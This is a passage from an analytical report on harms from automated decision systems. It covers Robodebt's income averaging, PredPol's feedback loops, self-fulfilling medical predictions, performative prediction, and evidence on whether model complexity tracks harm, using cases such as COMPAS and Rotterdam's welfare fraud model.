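Ministers said they were recovering taxpayers' money from people who had not been entitled to it. The government expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years. The Royal Commission found that the savings never reached the promised level, partly because DHS had overestimated the number and size of the debts and had to hire many temporary staff to deal with enquiries.

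The legal argument appeared in a 2017 advice from a lawyer at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy. The lawyer thought DHS could rely on averaged income "as a last resort" if a recipient had been given the chance to provide better information and had not. The argument has some appeal because agencies often have to decide on incomplete evidence, and if silence always prevented a debt, overpaid recipients could keep the money by ignoring letters. Glenn accepted a version of it, finding that the debts were accurate given the information DHS had when it made the decision.

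The Social Security Act bases entitlement on a person's actual income in each fortnight. An annual total is not evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight unless their earnings were steady, and a failure to reply does not change that. DHS could also have obtained the missing evidence from employers, as it had for years. The law allowed DHS to automate decisions, so using a computer was not in itself the fault.

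DSS officials had seen the problem before the scheme began. In November 2014 a policy official advised that a debt based on averaging "could be incorrect according to law" and that the department could not defend it in a tribunal. A DSS lawyer raised a similar doubt in December. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that one official who attended early meetings found the proposal laughable and another thought it so bad that he wanted to swear, but neither told DHS.

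In February 2015 DHS told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next month did not mention averaging, and stated that no legislation was necessary and that the way of assessing income would not change. Anyone who knew the averaging rule could have found its flaw with a few lines of arithmetic, but Cabinet had not been shown the rule, and recipients' debt notices did not explain the calculation.

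Several later checks also failed. Senior DSS officers gave the Ombudsman a false explanation of why the 2014 advice no longer applied, and ministers then cited his 2017 report as proof that the scheme was lawful. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly set aside debts because averaging alone could not prove them. DHS corrected those cases but kept using averaging, which was easier to continue because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. In August 2018 outside solicitors concluded in a draft advice that the method was not permissible, but DSS never had them finalise it.

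Two people then took their cases to the Federal Court. In the first, *Masterton*, DHS recalculated the debt as zero instead of defending averaging. It also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser. He concluded in September 2019 that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without evidence of steady income over exactly the period the employer had reported. Averaging is arithmetically correct under nearly the same condition. The government settled the second case, *Amato*, in November 2019, and the court declared that averaged income information could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. That month, the government announced that it would stop raising debts on averaged income alone.

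### Deaths, refunds and settlements

The Royal Commission's overview describes families who received debt notices at Christmas and young people "driven to despair by demands for payment", and concludes that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money." It mentions "an account of a young man's suicide" among the press reports of December 2016 and January 2017. The Commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The overview does not give a number of deaths or state that a debt caused any particular death.

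In 2020 the government decided to refund or cancel every debt that relied wholly or partly on averaging. It repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly $2,000 each, and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion. These figures do not show how many people owed nothing. Some had been overpaid, but the department had not lawfully calculated by how much.

A class action that began in November 2019 settled a year later. According to The New Daily (2023), the settlement was worth $1.2 billion, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts, with $112 million in compensation. Lawyers reopened the case using evidence the Royal Commission had uncovered, and on June 23, 2026, the Federal Court approved a further $475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of $3,800 each. The scheme cost the government more than $2.4 billion in total, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions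 as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

Parliament passed a law in September to exempt the payments from tax and from the income tests for other benefits. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that month that people should receive the money before the end of 2026. *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reports that the company that funded the class action has appealed over its payout.

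The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its findings in March 2026. It found that Mark Withnell, a DHS manager, had intentionally misled DSS officers preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015, and that Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It classed both as serious corrupt conduct but did not refer either person to prosecutors, because key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Scott Morrison, who had approved the scheme's development as minister and later became prime minister.

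The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also recommended that departments that automate decisions explain the process in plain language on their websites and open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. It asked the government to consider giving a public body the power to audit such systems for fairness, bias and ease of use. The recommendations cover automated decisions of any kind, including those based on simple arithmetic, such as averaging a year's income over 26 fortnights.

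## Predictive policing and medical predictions that change their own data

Robodebt's averaging rule was wrong, but it did not alter the tax records it used. Anyone with payslips could check a debt against information the scheme had not affected. A feedback loop makes that kind of check much harder. A crime forecast can create one if officers sent to the predicted areas record more crime there, and a medical forecast can create one if doctors withhold treatment from patients who seem likely to die.

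### PredPol and its earthquake formula

PredPol, an American company, sold police departments daily predictions of where crime was most likely. Each prediction covered a box about 500 feet (150 metres) wide that officers were meant to patrol when they had time. The company sent out more than 5.9 million predictions, according to The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021). It renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and in 2023 was preparing to close, according to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023).

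The method comes from earthquake statistics, where one shock raises the chance of aftershocks nearby. Statisticians call this a self-exciting point process. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give the formula for the crime rate in one box:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λ(t) is the expected number of crimes per day at time t, and μ is the box's background rate. The sum runs over all earlier crimes in the box, which happened at times tᵢ. Each crime sets off θ further crimes on average, and ω determines how quickly that effect fades.

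Suppose a box has a background rate of 0.1 crimes a day, with θ = 0.3 and ω = 0.2. A burglary yesterday adds 0.3 × 0.2 × e^(−0.2) = 0.049 to today's rate, and a burglary ten days ago adds 0.008. The forecast is 0.1 + 0.049 + 0.008 = 0.157 crimes. Forecasting for a whole city requires a background rate for every box, but anyone with a spreadsheet could calculate the forecast for one box. PredPol also published its algorithm in a peer-reviewed journal, which few of its competitors did.

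PredPol's only inputs are the type, place and time of past crimes. Its founders presented this as a protection against racial bias, but police records contain only the crimes that someone reported or an officer discovered. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) collects evidence that policing affects these records much more for some offences than for others. Levitt's 1998 study of 26 large American cities found that 10% more officers per resident was associated with only a 1.54% rise in the reporting rate for household thefts. In New York, arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003, after the police changed their enforcement strategy. A feedback loop is therefore a much more serious risk for drug offences than for burglary.

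### The Oakland simulation

To measure how far police records differ from actual crime, researchers need data on crime that do not come from the police. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) estimated drug use in Oakland, California, by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. Drug use was fairly even across Oakland by their estimate, but drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods than elsewhere.

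Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police's drug crime records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. The predictions had no effect on the records, so there was no feedback loop, and the algorithm reproduced a pattern the records already contained.

In another run, they increased the number of recorded crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent officers, and fed the extra crimes into later forecasts. The predicted gap between targeted places and the rest of the city became much larger than in the original run. The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows what would happen if patrols found that much extra crime, not whether they do.

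PredPol objected that it does not predict drug crime, because police can enforce drug laws selectively (Mic, *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*). That is a good reason not to treat the Oakland figures as PredPol's real effects. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights research group HRDAG, Lum and Isaac reply that they chose drug crime because an independent survey existed, and that the loop in their simulation does not depend on their estimates of drug use. Isaac also cites emails from 2012 and 2013 in which a PredPol lobbyist told the San Francisco police that drug crime was among the offences it predicted.

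### Two districts with equal crime

Imagine a city with one patrol officer and two districts, A and B. Crime is equally common in both, and the officer has a 50% chance of finding a crime on any visit. By chance, the records start with 11 crimes in A and 10 in B. If the police always send the officer to the district with more recorded crime, the officer will go to A every day. After 100 days, A will have about 61 recorded crimes and B will still have 10, so A will seem to have six times as much crime. The same thing would happen if B really had twice as much crime as A, because nobody would be in B to record it.

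Ensign and colleagues analysed a less extreme rule, in which the officer chooses a district at random in proportion to its records. They modelled it as an urn starting with 11 red balls for district A and 10 black balls for district B. Each day the officer draws a ball, visits the district it represents and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour.

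The share of patrols going to A eventually settles at a random value that depends on the starting counts and early luck. Starting from counts of 11 and 10, it ends up between about 32% and 73% in 19 cities out of 20. Collecting more data does not help, because the police collect it in the same lopsided way.

Ensign and colleagues prove that if the process runs forever, a district with even slightly more crime than the other eventually gets every patrol. In their example, the crime rates are 10% and 11%, so a proportional split would send 52% of patrols to the second district. With rates this close, and starting from ten records each, the second district would typically need hundreds of billions of recorded crimes before it received 90% of patrols. Patrols shift faster if the gap is wider or if the software discards old records, as PredPol does.

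The researchers also used Lum and Isaac's Oakland data to compare the neighbourhood with the most recorded drug incidents, which had 609, with a randomly chosen one, which had 7. Estimated drug use was only 56% higher in the first neighbourhood, so it should have received 61% of patrols. When only officers' discoveries went into the urn, the first neighbourhood received all the patrols.

Reports from residents weaken the loop, because people can call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. If reports and discoveries count equally, the urn formula gives the first neighbourhood about 66% of patrols instead of the correct 61%. This error is much smaller, but the calculation assumes that residents report crime in proportion to how much there is.

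Ensign and colleagues correct the loop by discarding some of the crimes that officers discover. The police keep each one with a probability equal to the share of patrols that went to the other district. Suppose A now gets 90% of patrols:

| District | Visits in 100 days | Crimes found | Share kept | Crimes added to the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 45 | 10% | 4.5 |
| B | 10 | 5 | 90% | 4.5 |

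The additions are equal because crime is equal, so A's lead matters less over time and patrols move toward an even split. The correction changes only the inputs, so a police department could apply it without altering the software. In 300 one-year simulations of PredPol's model, the uncorrected forecasts fluctuated wildly and did not settle at the right rates. The corrected forecasts were still noisy but stayed around the right rates.

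The correction requires some patrols in every district, because if the police never visit B, they make no discoveries there to keep. Departments also need to know where their officers went, and many apparently do not. The Markup asked 38 departments for data on visits to boxes where crime was predicted, and only two supplied any.

### The Los Angeles trial and later accuracy checks

The best field evidence on bias comes from a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 boxes drawn by either PredPol's algorithm or a police analyst. The choice was random, and officers did not know which map they had. The maps targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

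*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports 169 arrests inside the boxes on analyst days and 326 on algorithm days, after adjusting for one division that had fewer algorithm days. Black and Latino people accounted for 88% of the arrests on analyst days and 90% on algorithm days, a difference that chance could easily explain. Total arrests across the divisions did not rise significantly. The researchers attribute the extra arrests in the boxes to the algorithm selecting places with more crime. Arrests per recorded crime were about the same under both maps in two divisions, and lower under the algorithm in the third.

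This is strong evidence that the algorithm did not immediately make arrests more racially skewed than the analysts' maps did. Brantingham and colleagues disclose that two of them co-founded PredPol and served as directors, but the random assignment limits how much this could have influenced the result. The trial does not show whether the analysts' maps were fair.

The trial was also poorly suited to detecting a slow feedback loop, because the algorithm and the analysts worked in the same divisions and used the same records. If patrols on algorithm days had added extra crimes to a neighbourhood's records, those crimes could have influenced the analysts' maps, and the difference between the two would have shrunk. Dividing arrests by recorded crime could also hide crime that was recorded only because of the patrols. Brantingham and colleagues warn that their result may not hold for systems that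 use arrests, or offences that police can choose whether to pursue.

A feedback loop also requires officers to act on the predictions. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) cites the publication's earlier finding that in 11 departments, arrest rates in predicted areas were the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime that day. In Plainfield, New Jersey, officers visited only 129 of 23,760 predicted boxes in about ten months of 2018. Officials there said they had never used the software to direct patrols and that these visits were coincidences.

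Almost nobody acted on Plainfield's predictions, so The Markup could test them without worrying that patrols had deterred crime. In boxes without a patrol, 0.6% of robbery and assault predictions and 0.1% of burglary predictions matched a reported crime. These rates are low partly because the software was designed to issue about 80 predictions a day for a few types of crime, in a city that never reported more than 22 crimes of all types in a day. Its low sensitivity is a more serious failing. The predictions matched only 20 of 139 robberies and assaults and 8 of 116 burglaries.

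To measure a real feedback loop, researchers would have to show that predictions changed where officers went, that the officers then recorded extra crime, and that the extra records changed later predictions. None of these studies followed all three steps in a working police department. The Los Angeles trial comes closest because its officers logged the time they spent in the boxes, but its software used mostly crimes reported by victims. Lum and Isaac's simulation is still a good reason not to feed arrests or drug offences into such a model.

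### How an accurate prediction can harm patients

A medical prediction can change its own data after a single use, without any retraining. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that gives radiotherapy to patients with advanced cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for patients who are likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows.

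Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. When all of them get radiotherapy, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survive for six months. The model learns these rates, and the hospital stops giving radiotherapy to anyone whose predicted survival is below 50%, which means everyone with a fast-growing tumour. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, and in this example it has no effect on slow-growing ones. Without it, only 20 of the 100 patients with fast-growing tumours survive for six months.

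| Who gets radiotherapy | Survivors, slow-growing tumours | Survivors, fast-growing tumours | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

Because the model gives only two different predictions, its AUROC is the average of the share of survivors who had the higher prediction and the share of deaths that had the lower one. Before the policy changed, AUROC was (60/100 + 60/100) / 2 = 0.60. Afterwards it was (60/80 + 80/120) / 2 = 0.71. The new policy caused 20 more deaths, but a hospital that monitors only AUROC will conclude that its model has improved.

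Acting on a model's predictions can also make the model look worse. Suppose a model predicts a 30% risk of heart attack for 100 patients and a 10% risk for another 100, none of whom takes preventive drugs. Doctors then treat the first group and halve its risk. This prevents 15 heart attacks, but the AUROC falls from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' risks are now closer. The hospital might then withdraw the model even though using it prevents heart attacks. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives a similar example, in which models predict which patients will return to hospital and extra care after discharge can prevent the predicted return.

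The radiotherapy case is hypothetical, but doctors face a similar problem with the ICH score, which rates a bleed in the brain from 0 to 6. The score uses the patient's age and level of consciousness, the size and location of the bleed, and whether blood has reached the brain's fluid-filled spaces. *The critical care management of spontaneous intracranial hemorrhage* reports that most early deaths from such bleeds follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life support. The review warns that this distorts the measured accuracy of such scores, and advises doctors not to limit treatment because of a score alone.

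Suppose doctors withdraw life support from all 100 patients with a score of 5, of whom 30 would have survived with full treatment. The records will show 100 deaths, and the score will look perfectly accurate. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes the 30 patients who died because of the prediction from the 70 who would have died anyway, for whom it changed only how they died. The records don't show which patients belong to which group. *Association of the ICH Score With Withdrawal of Life‐Sustaining Treatment* notes that the doctors who first described the score cautioned against using it to predict outcomes.

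### Why good calibration can mean that nothing changed

A calibration check would have revealed the problem in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived once the hospital stopped treating them. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after it comes into use is useless for deciding on treatment.

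A model calibrated on old data predicts the outcomes patients had under the old treatment policy. If it is still calibrated after doctors start using it, patients in each group are having the same outcomes as before. So either the doctors are treating each group as they always did, or they have changed a treatment that makes no difference to that group. In both cases, using the model has not helped patients live longer.

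The proof assumes that there are two types of patient, that doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, and that the mix of patients stays the same. With more varied patients, a model could stay calibrated even if using it changed who lived and who died. If a new policy saved ten people with a predicted risk of 30% and killed ten others with the same predicted risk, the death rate among people with that prediction would still be 30%. A model that is well calibrated after deployment may therefore have had no effect, or its harms and benefits may have cancelled out.

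Poor calibration does not prove harm either. In the heart attack example, the predicted risk was 30% but the observed rate was 15% because the treatment worked.

### Performative prediction

A common response to poor calibration is to retrain the model on recent data. The retrained radiotherapy model would predict 20% survival for fast-growing tumours, which is now correct. This is still below 50%, so the hospital would continue to withhold treatment, and retraining again would give the same result. The model would be accurate, but 20 more patients out of every 200 would die than under the old policy.

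Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of such situations. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes what it predicts. The theory describes a model by its parameters, θ, and writes D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people use that model. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures the model's error on a case z. A model θₛ is performatively stable if

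θₛ = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₛ)

Among all possible models, θₛ has the lowest average error on the data that its own use produces, so retraining it on that data gives the same model.

A lender's higher charges for risky applicants can make some of them default. Suppose that 10% of a group would default without any extra charge, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the default rate. If the lender predicts 10%, then 10% + 0.5 × 10% = 15% will default. Retraining raises the prediction to 15%, after which 17.5% default, then 18.75%, and so on towards 20%. A prediction of 20% is stable and perfectly calibrated because it produces a default rate of exactly 20%, but the extra charges cause half of those defaults.

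Retraining does not always settle like this. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the usual guarantee that repeated retraining leads to a single stable point if ε < γ/β. ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β how quickly the slope of the loss can change. With squared error, the lender's ε is 0.5 and γ/β is 1, so the condition holds.

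Rules with a sharp cut-off can violate this condition. When the police always patrol the district with more recorded crime, a difference of one record can redirect every patrol. The two-district city has two stable outcomes, with all patrols in A or all in B, and which one occurs depends on the starting records.

A stable model is not necessarily a good one. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish it from the performatively optimal model, which has the lowest error when each candidate is tested on the data that its own use would produce. Under some conditions the two are close, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that in some problems the only stable model has the highest error of any candidate. Even the optimal model only minimises prediction error, whereas patients and borrowers mainly care about survival and staying out of default.

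### What monitoring can detect and what needs a comparison

Hospitals and police departments can learn a lot from routine monitoring if they record how people acted on predictions as well as whether the predictions came true. A hospital that tracked treatment and survival by tumour type would have noticed that it had stopped treating patients with fast-growing tumours and that more of them were dying. A police department that logged patrols and separated crimes discovered by officers from those reported by residents could check whether recorded crime rose only where officers went.

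A change in AUROC can also show whether using a model helps or harms patients, if the earlier treatment policy is known. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that when doctors switch to treating only patients with a good predicted outcome, a rise in AUROC indicates harm if they used to treat everyone and benefit if they used to treat no one. These rules depend on the same simplifying assumptions as the calibration proof. The researchers criticise American and European medical regulators for focusing mostly on predictive performance in their guidance on monitoring.

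Monitoring cannot establish why outcomes changed, because a new drug, a bad winter or a different mix of patients could coincide with the model's introduction. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, which gives randomly chosen doctors or clinics access to the model and withholds it from the rest. The difference in their patients' outcomes then measures the effect of using the model, regardless of how its AUROC changes. Running a model silently, as Mass General Brigham did with the second version of Epic's sepsis model, shows how well it predicts before anyone acts on it, but not whether acting on it helps.

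For predictive policing, the comparison would have to last long enough for a feedback loop to develop. Some districts would use the forecasts for months while others did not, and each group would keep its own records. Researchers would also need to survey victims, because a feedback loop would distort police records. The survey would be less useful for drug offences, which often have no victim to interview.

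A cheaper option is to make a small share of decisions at random. DUO's random checks on student grants measured misuse among students whom the risk profile had not selected. Occasional random patrols would likewise show what officers find in places the forecast does not flag. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to deaths that followed an earlier prediction, much as Ensign and colleagues discard some discovered crimes. But if doctors have withdrawn life support from every patient with a certain score, reweighting cannot show how many would have lived. Doctors cannot ethically withhold a treatment at random once they know it works, so a hospital needs to run its trial while that is still uncertain.

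## Whether complexity tracks harm

Testing whether complex models do more harm than simple ones also requires comparing them, ideally using two models that do the same job for the same people. The six systems did different jobs, so they don't allow that comparison, but they can show which properties the worst cases had in common.

### The six systems side by side

The severity ratings below are judgements. The years run from early or widespread use to the first real fix.

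| System | Complexity | Autonomy | Scale | Feedback | Severity of harm | Years until correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic sepsis alert, version 1 | Low: a regression on about 50 inputs, though Epic kept it secret | Low: a pop-up that started no treatment | Very large: hundreds of hospitals | Possible: an alert that prompts an antibiotic order raises the next score | Uncertain: missed cases and false alarms, but no death traced to it | 4: from 2018 to version 2 in 2022, which many hospitals have not adopted |
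| Cost score | Unknown: the vendor has not published the equation | Medium: the score picked candidates, and doctors barely changed the result | Very large: such tools score about 200 million people a year | Possible: past spending is an input, and the program changes spending | Serious: sicker Black patients missed out on extra care, with unknown effects on their health | At least 12: on sale by 2007, with a fix still planned in 2019 |
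| Kidney equation | Very low: a blood test, an age and two yes-or-no facts | High at the transplant cut-off: the number decided when waiting time began | Very large: laboratories across the United States | None of its own: the estimate does not alter the blood test behind it | Severe: a median of 1.7 years of lost waiting time among candidates who received a correction | 12 to a new formula, 14 to corrected waiting times |
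| DUO profile | Very low: three criteria and a lookup table | Limited: caseworkers chose whom to visit, and inspectors gathered the evidence | Medium: more than 350,000 students at one agency | Possible at the design stage, but the records are missing | Serious: intrusive visits, and penalties that sometimes exceeded €10,000 | 11: from 2012 to 2023 |
| Income averaging | Lowest: a single division | High from 2016: a computer raised debts when people did not reply | Large: refunds to about 381,000 people | None: the debts did not alter the tax records | Severe: unlawful debts and trauma, with reports of suicides | 4: from July 2015 to November 2019 |
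| PredPol | Low: one short formula for each box on the map | Low: officers could ignore the boxes, and often did | Large: more than 5.9 million predictions | Plausible for drug crime, but shown only in simulations | Unknown: no study traced harm to particular people | Never: the company was preparing to close 12 years after its Los Angeles trial began |

Complexity explains almost none of the differences in harm among the six systems, because it hardly varies. Five of the six used simple methods, yet the harm ranges from unknown to severe, and the crudest calculation caused some of the worst harm. A complex model might have done more harm in the same job, so these cases do not show that complexity is harmless.

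The severity of harm tracks autonomy more closely than complexity. In both of the severe cases, a number took effect through a fixed rule, and people had little chance to stop it. The same income averaging formula did much less damage when staff had to look for payslips first, which is stronger evidence than the table.

The DUO profile doesn't fit this explanation well. People chose every student who got a visit, so a rule that exempted any system with human involvement would have exempted DUO's. The harm was still serious, because the caseworkers made the bias worse. Human involvement protects people only if the humans have better information than the model and use it well.

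Feedback tracks harm less closely than the other features do. The two most harmful systems, the kidney equation and income averaging, had no feedback loop of their own, so a rule triggered by feedback alone would have missed them. PredPol has the best-known loop but the least evidence of harm to specific people. Every system operated on at least a moderate scale, but that may only be because outsiders rarely investigate small ones.

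Some of these ratings could easily change. The sepsis alert, for example, would belong among the severe cases despite its low autonomy if its misses led to even a few deaths a year across hundreds of hospitals. Nobody has studied whether they do.

### What a fair sample would need

All six systems are in the table because something went wrong, so the table can't be used to estimate risk. Suppose a government runs 1,000 simple models and 50 complex ones, and 10 of the simple ones and 5 of the complex ones cause serious harm. A list of the harmful models would contain twice as many simple models as complex ones, even though a complex model was ten times as likely to cause serious harm.

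A model's complexity can also affect whether people discover the harm it causes. Auditors could work out what was wrong with DUO's profile from a few pages of scoring rules, but a similar fault in a secret model with hundreds of inputs might never be found. On the other hand, investigators may never think to examine a spreadsheet that a benefits office has used for 20 years.

A fair test would start from a complete list of the models in one field, such as municipal welfare, and draw simple and complex ones at random. One team would then measure harm in the same way for each model, including errors that affected people who never complained, and divide each model's total by the number of people it scored. The team would also need to compare models that inform decisions of similar importance, because agencies may use their simplest and most elaborate models for quite different decisions.

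The Dutch Algorithm Register, a public record of government algorithms, could supply part of such a list, but its entries don't measure harm. *Researchworthiness*, one of these entries, describes Smart Check, a welfare model that Amsterdam abandoned in 2023. The entry marks the model as out of use but still describes it as better than staff at choosing which applications to investigate.

### COMPAS and a model with two inputs

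Researchers can avoid most of these problems by giving simple and complex models the same task. The best-known comparison involves COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) found that a linear model with two inputs was nearly as accurate as COMPAS, which has 137.

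The small model's two inputs were age and number of previous convictions. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*, it was almost identical to COMPAS in both accuracy and bias. ProPublica had found that COMPAS was almost twice as likely to give a wrong high-risk label to Black defendants as to white ones. Using 135 fewer inputs than COMPAS therefore barely changed this bias.

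*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment on the same Florida data. COMPAS was right in 65% of cases, and a logistic regression on five facts about each defendant was right in 68%. In data from another state, the half of people whom a regression ranked as most likely to return to prison included 80% of those who did return, compared with 74% for the LSI-R, an established checklist. The regressions had an advantage because the researchers fitted them to local records, whereas COMPAS and the LSI-R have to work in many places.

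Dressel and Farid also reported that COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice, but others dispute this part of their work. Lin and colleagues got the same result when people read very short descriptions and learned after each guess whether they were right. People did much worse when they got no feedback and the outcome was rarer. In one dataset, where only 11% of defendants were rearrested for a violent crime, people were right 60% of the time, while COMPAS and a regression were each right 89% of the time. Predicting that nobody would be rearrested would also have been right 89% of the time. *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* also reports that an algorithm was more accurate than individual people. These results don't affect the finding about the two-input model.

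COMPAS is a weak test of complexity, though, because it is long and secret but not especially complicated. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin points out that experts designed it without machine learning, and that people could understand it if its owner published it. The comparison mainly shows that a long questionnaire added little to two obvious facts.

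A longer form does carry a higher risk of typing errors. If staff mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99^130, or about 73%, in a form with 130 entries and 2% in a form with two. Rudin reports that typing errors in COMPAS forms are common and have sometimes determined whether a defendant got bail.

Rudin also describes a machine-learned model simple enough for a judge to memorise. An algorithm searched for the best short list of rules and produced one that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three earlier offences. These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS in the Florida data. More complex machine learning methods did no better than interpretable ones across several definitions of reoffending.

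### Regression and machine learning in medicine

In *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019) compared the AUROCs of 282 pairs of models from 71 studies that had tried both logistic regression and machine learning on the same clinical problem. In the 145 comparisons they judged to be at low risk of bias, the average difference was zero. In the other 137, machine learning had a higher AUROC on average, by an amount roughly equivalent to a rise from 0.80 to 0.85.

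A comparison could count as biased if, for example, the researchers gave the two methods different inputs, or tested a model on data they had already used to tune it. The second mistake tends to favour flexible models, which are better at fitting the quirks of a particular dataset. Much of the apparent advantage of machine learning in these studies probably came from such mistakes.

Given the margin of error around the average difference of zero, machine learning could score about 0.03 higher or lower than a regression with an AUROC of 0.80. The studies were also small (half had 1,250 patients or fewer) and are now old (all appeared in 2016 or 2017). Most of the neural networks had a single hidden layer, which is tiny by current standards. Christodoulou and colleagues excluded models that analyze images, and they could not compare calibration because 79% of the studies did not address it.

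Newer reviews reach a similar conclusion for tabular data. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* covers models that predict which stroke patients will not benefit from clot removal. Regressions averaged an AUROC of 0.83 and ranged from 0.78 to 0.87. Machine learning models averaged 0.81 but ranged from 0.65 to 0.98, a spread the reviewers suspect is due to small samples. Although the averages are close, a hospital that picked one of these models on reputation would take a much bigger risk with machine learning. *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology* cites a review of breast cancer models in which the gain from machine learning was negligible, and finds poor methods in both regression and machine learning studies.

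*Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that no method is best everywhere. Machine learning is clearly better at reading scans and free text. Regression does well with a modest number of patients and a few meaningful measurements, as in much hospital data. One study the paper cites found that a random forest may need more than 20 times as many outcome events per input as a regression. Hu, Zhang and colleagues would rather hospitals spend money on better data than on more complex models.

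Complex models sometimes outperform simple ones by a wide margin on tabular data too. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die. On one dataset, a neural network had an AUROC of 0.86 and logistic regression had 0.77. On another dataset, the gap was only about 0.02. A difference of 0.09 is large enough to matter to patients, so a hospital that insists on a simple model may be giving up real benefits. Version 2 of Epic's sepsis model was also more accurate than version 1, although Epic changed much more than the method.

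*Machine-learning-based prediction models for high-need high-cost patients* compares models on almost the same task as the cost score, predicting which patients will be expensive, and reports the following AUROCs.

| Inputs | Logistic regression | Gradient-boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical data and past costs | 0.824 | 0.844 |
| Age, sex and past costs | 0.821 | 0.841 |
| Clinical data only | 0.708 | 0.716 |

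Switching from regression to boosted trees improved predictive performance by 0.02, while removing past costs from the inputs reduced it by about 0.12. The choice of inputs therefore mattered about six times as much as the choice of method. Neither choice would have fixed the bias that Obermeyer and colleagues found, which came from predicting cost instead of health needs.

All of these comparisons involve models with one narrow output, such as a risk of death, so they can't be used to judge the dangers of a large language model, which can do thousands of tasks.

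### Fraud models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Rotterdam had the closest thing to a complex version of DUO's profile. From 2017 to 2021, the city used machine learning to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules, and each year it investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people. It asked some for documents and sent investigators to the homes of others, where they reportedly counted toothbrushes.

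Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, obtained the model, its code and its training data. The model used gradient-boosted trees, as did version 2 of Epic's sepsis alert. The model Lighthouse Reports obtained had 500 trees and 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance.

Despite its complexity, the model was only 50% more accurate than choosing people at random, according to the city's own evaluation. Random checks had found violations, many of them unintentional, among about 21% of recipients. If the 50% refers to the share of investigations that find a violation, the model would raise that share from 21% to about 32%.

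To measure bias, Lighthouse scored everyone in the training data twice, first as if they all spoke good Dutch and then as if they all spoke poor Dutch, changing nothing else. Poor Dutch made a person about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged. Students with a non-European background were about twice as likely as others to get a high-risk score from DUO's three criteria. The two figures measure different things in different populations, so their closeness means little, but they give no reason to think that the model with 315 inputs was much more dangerous than the one with three.

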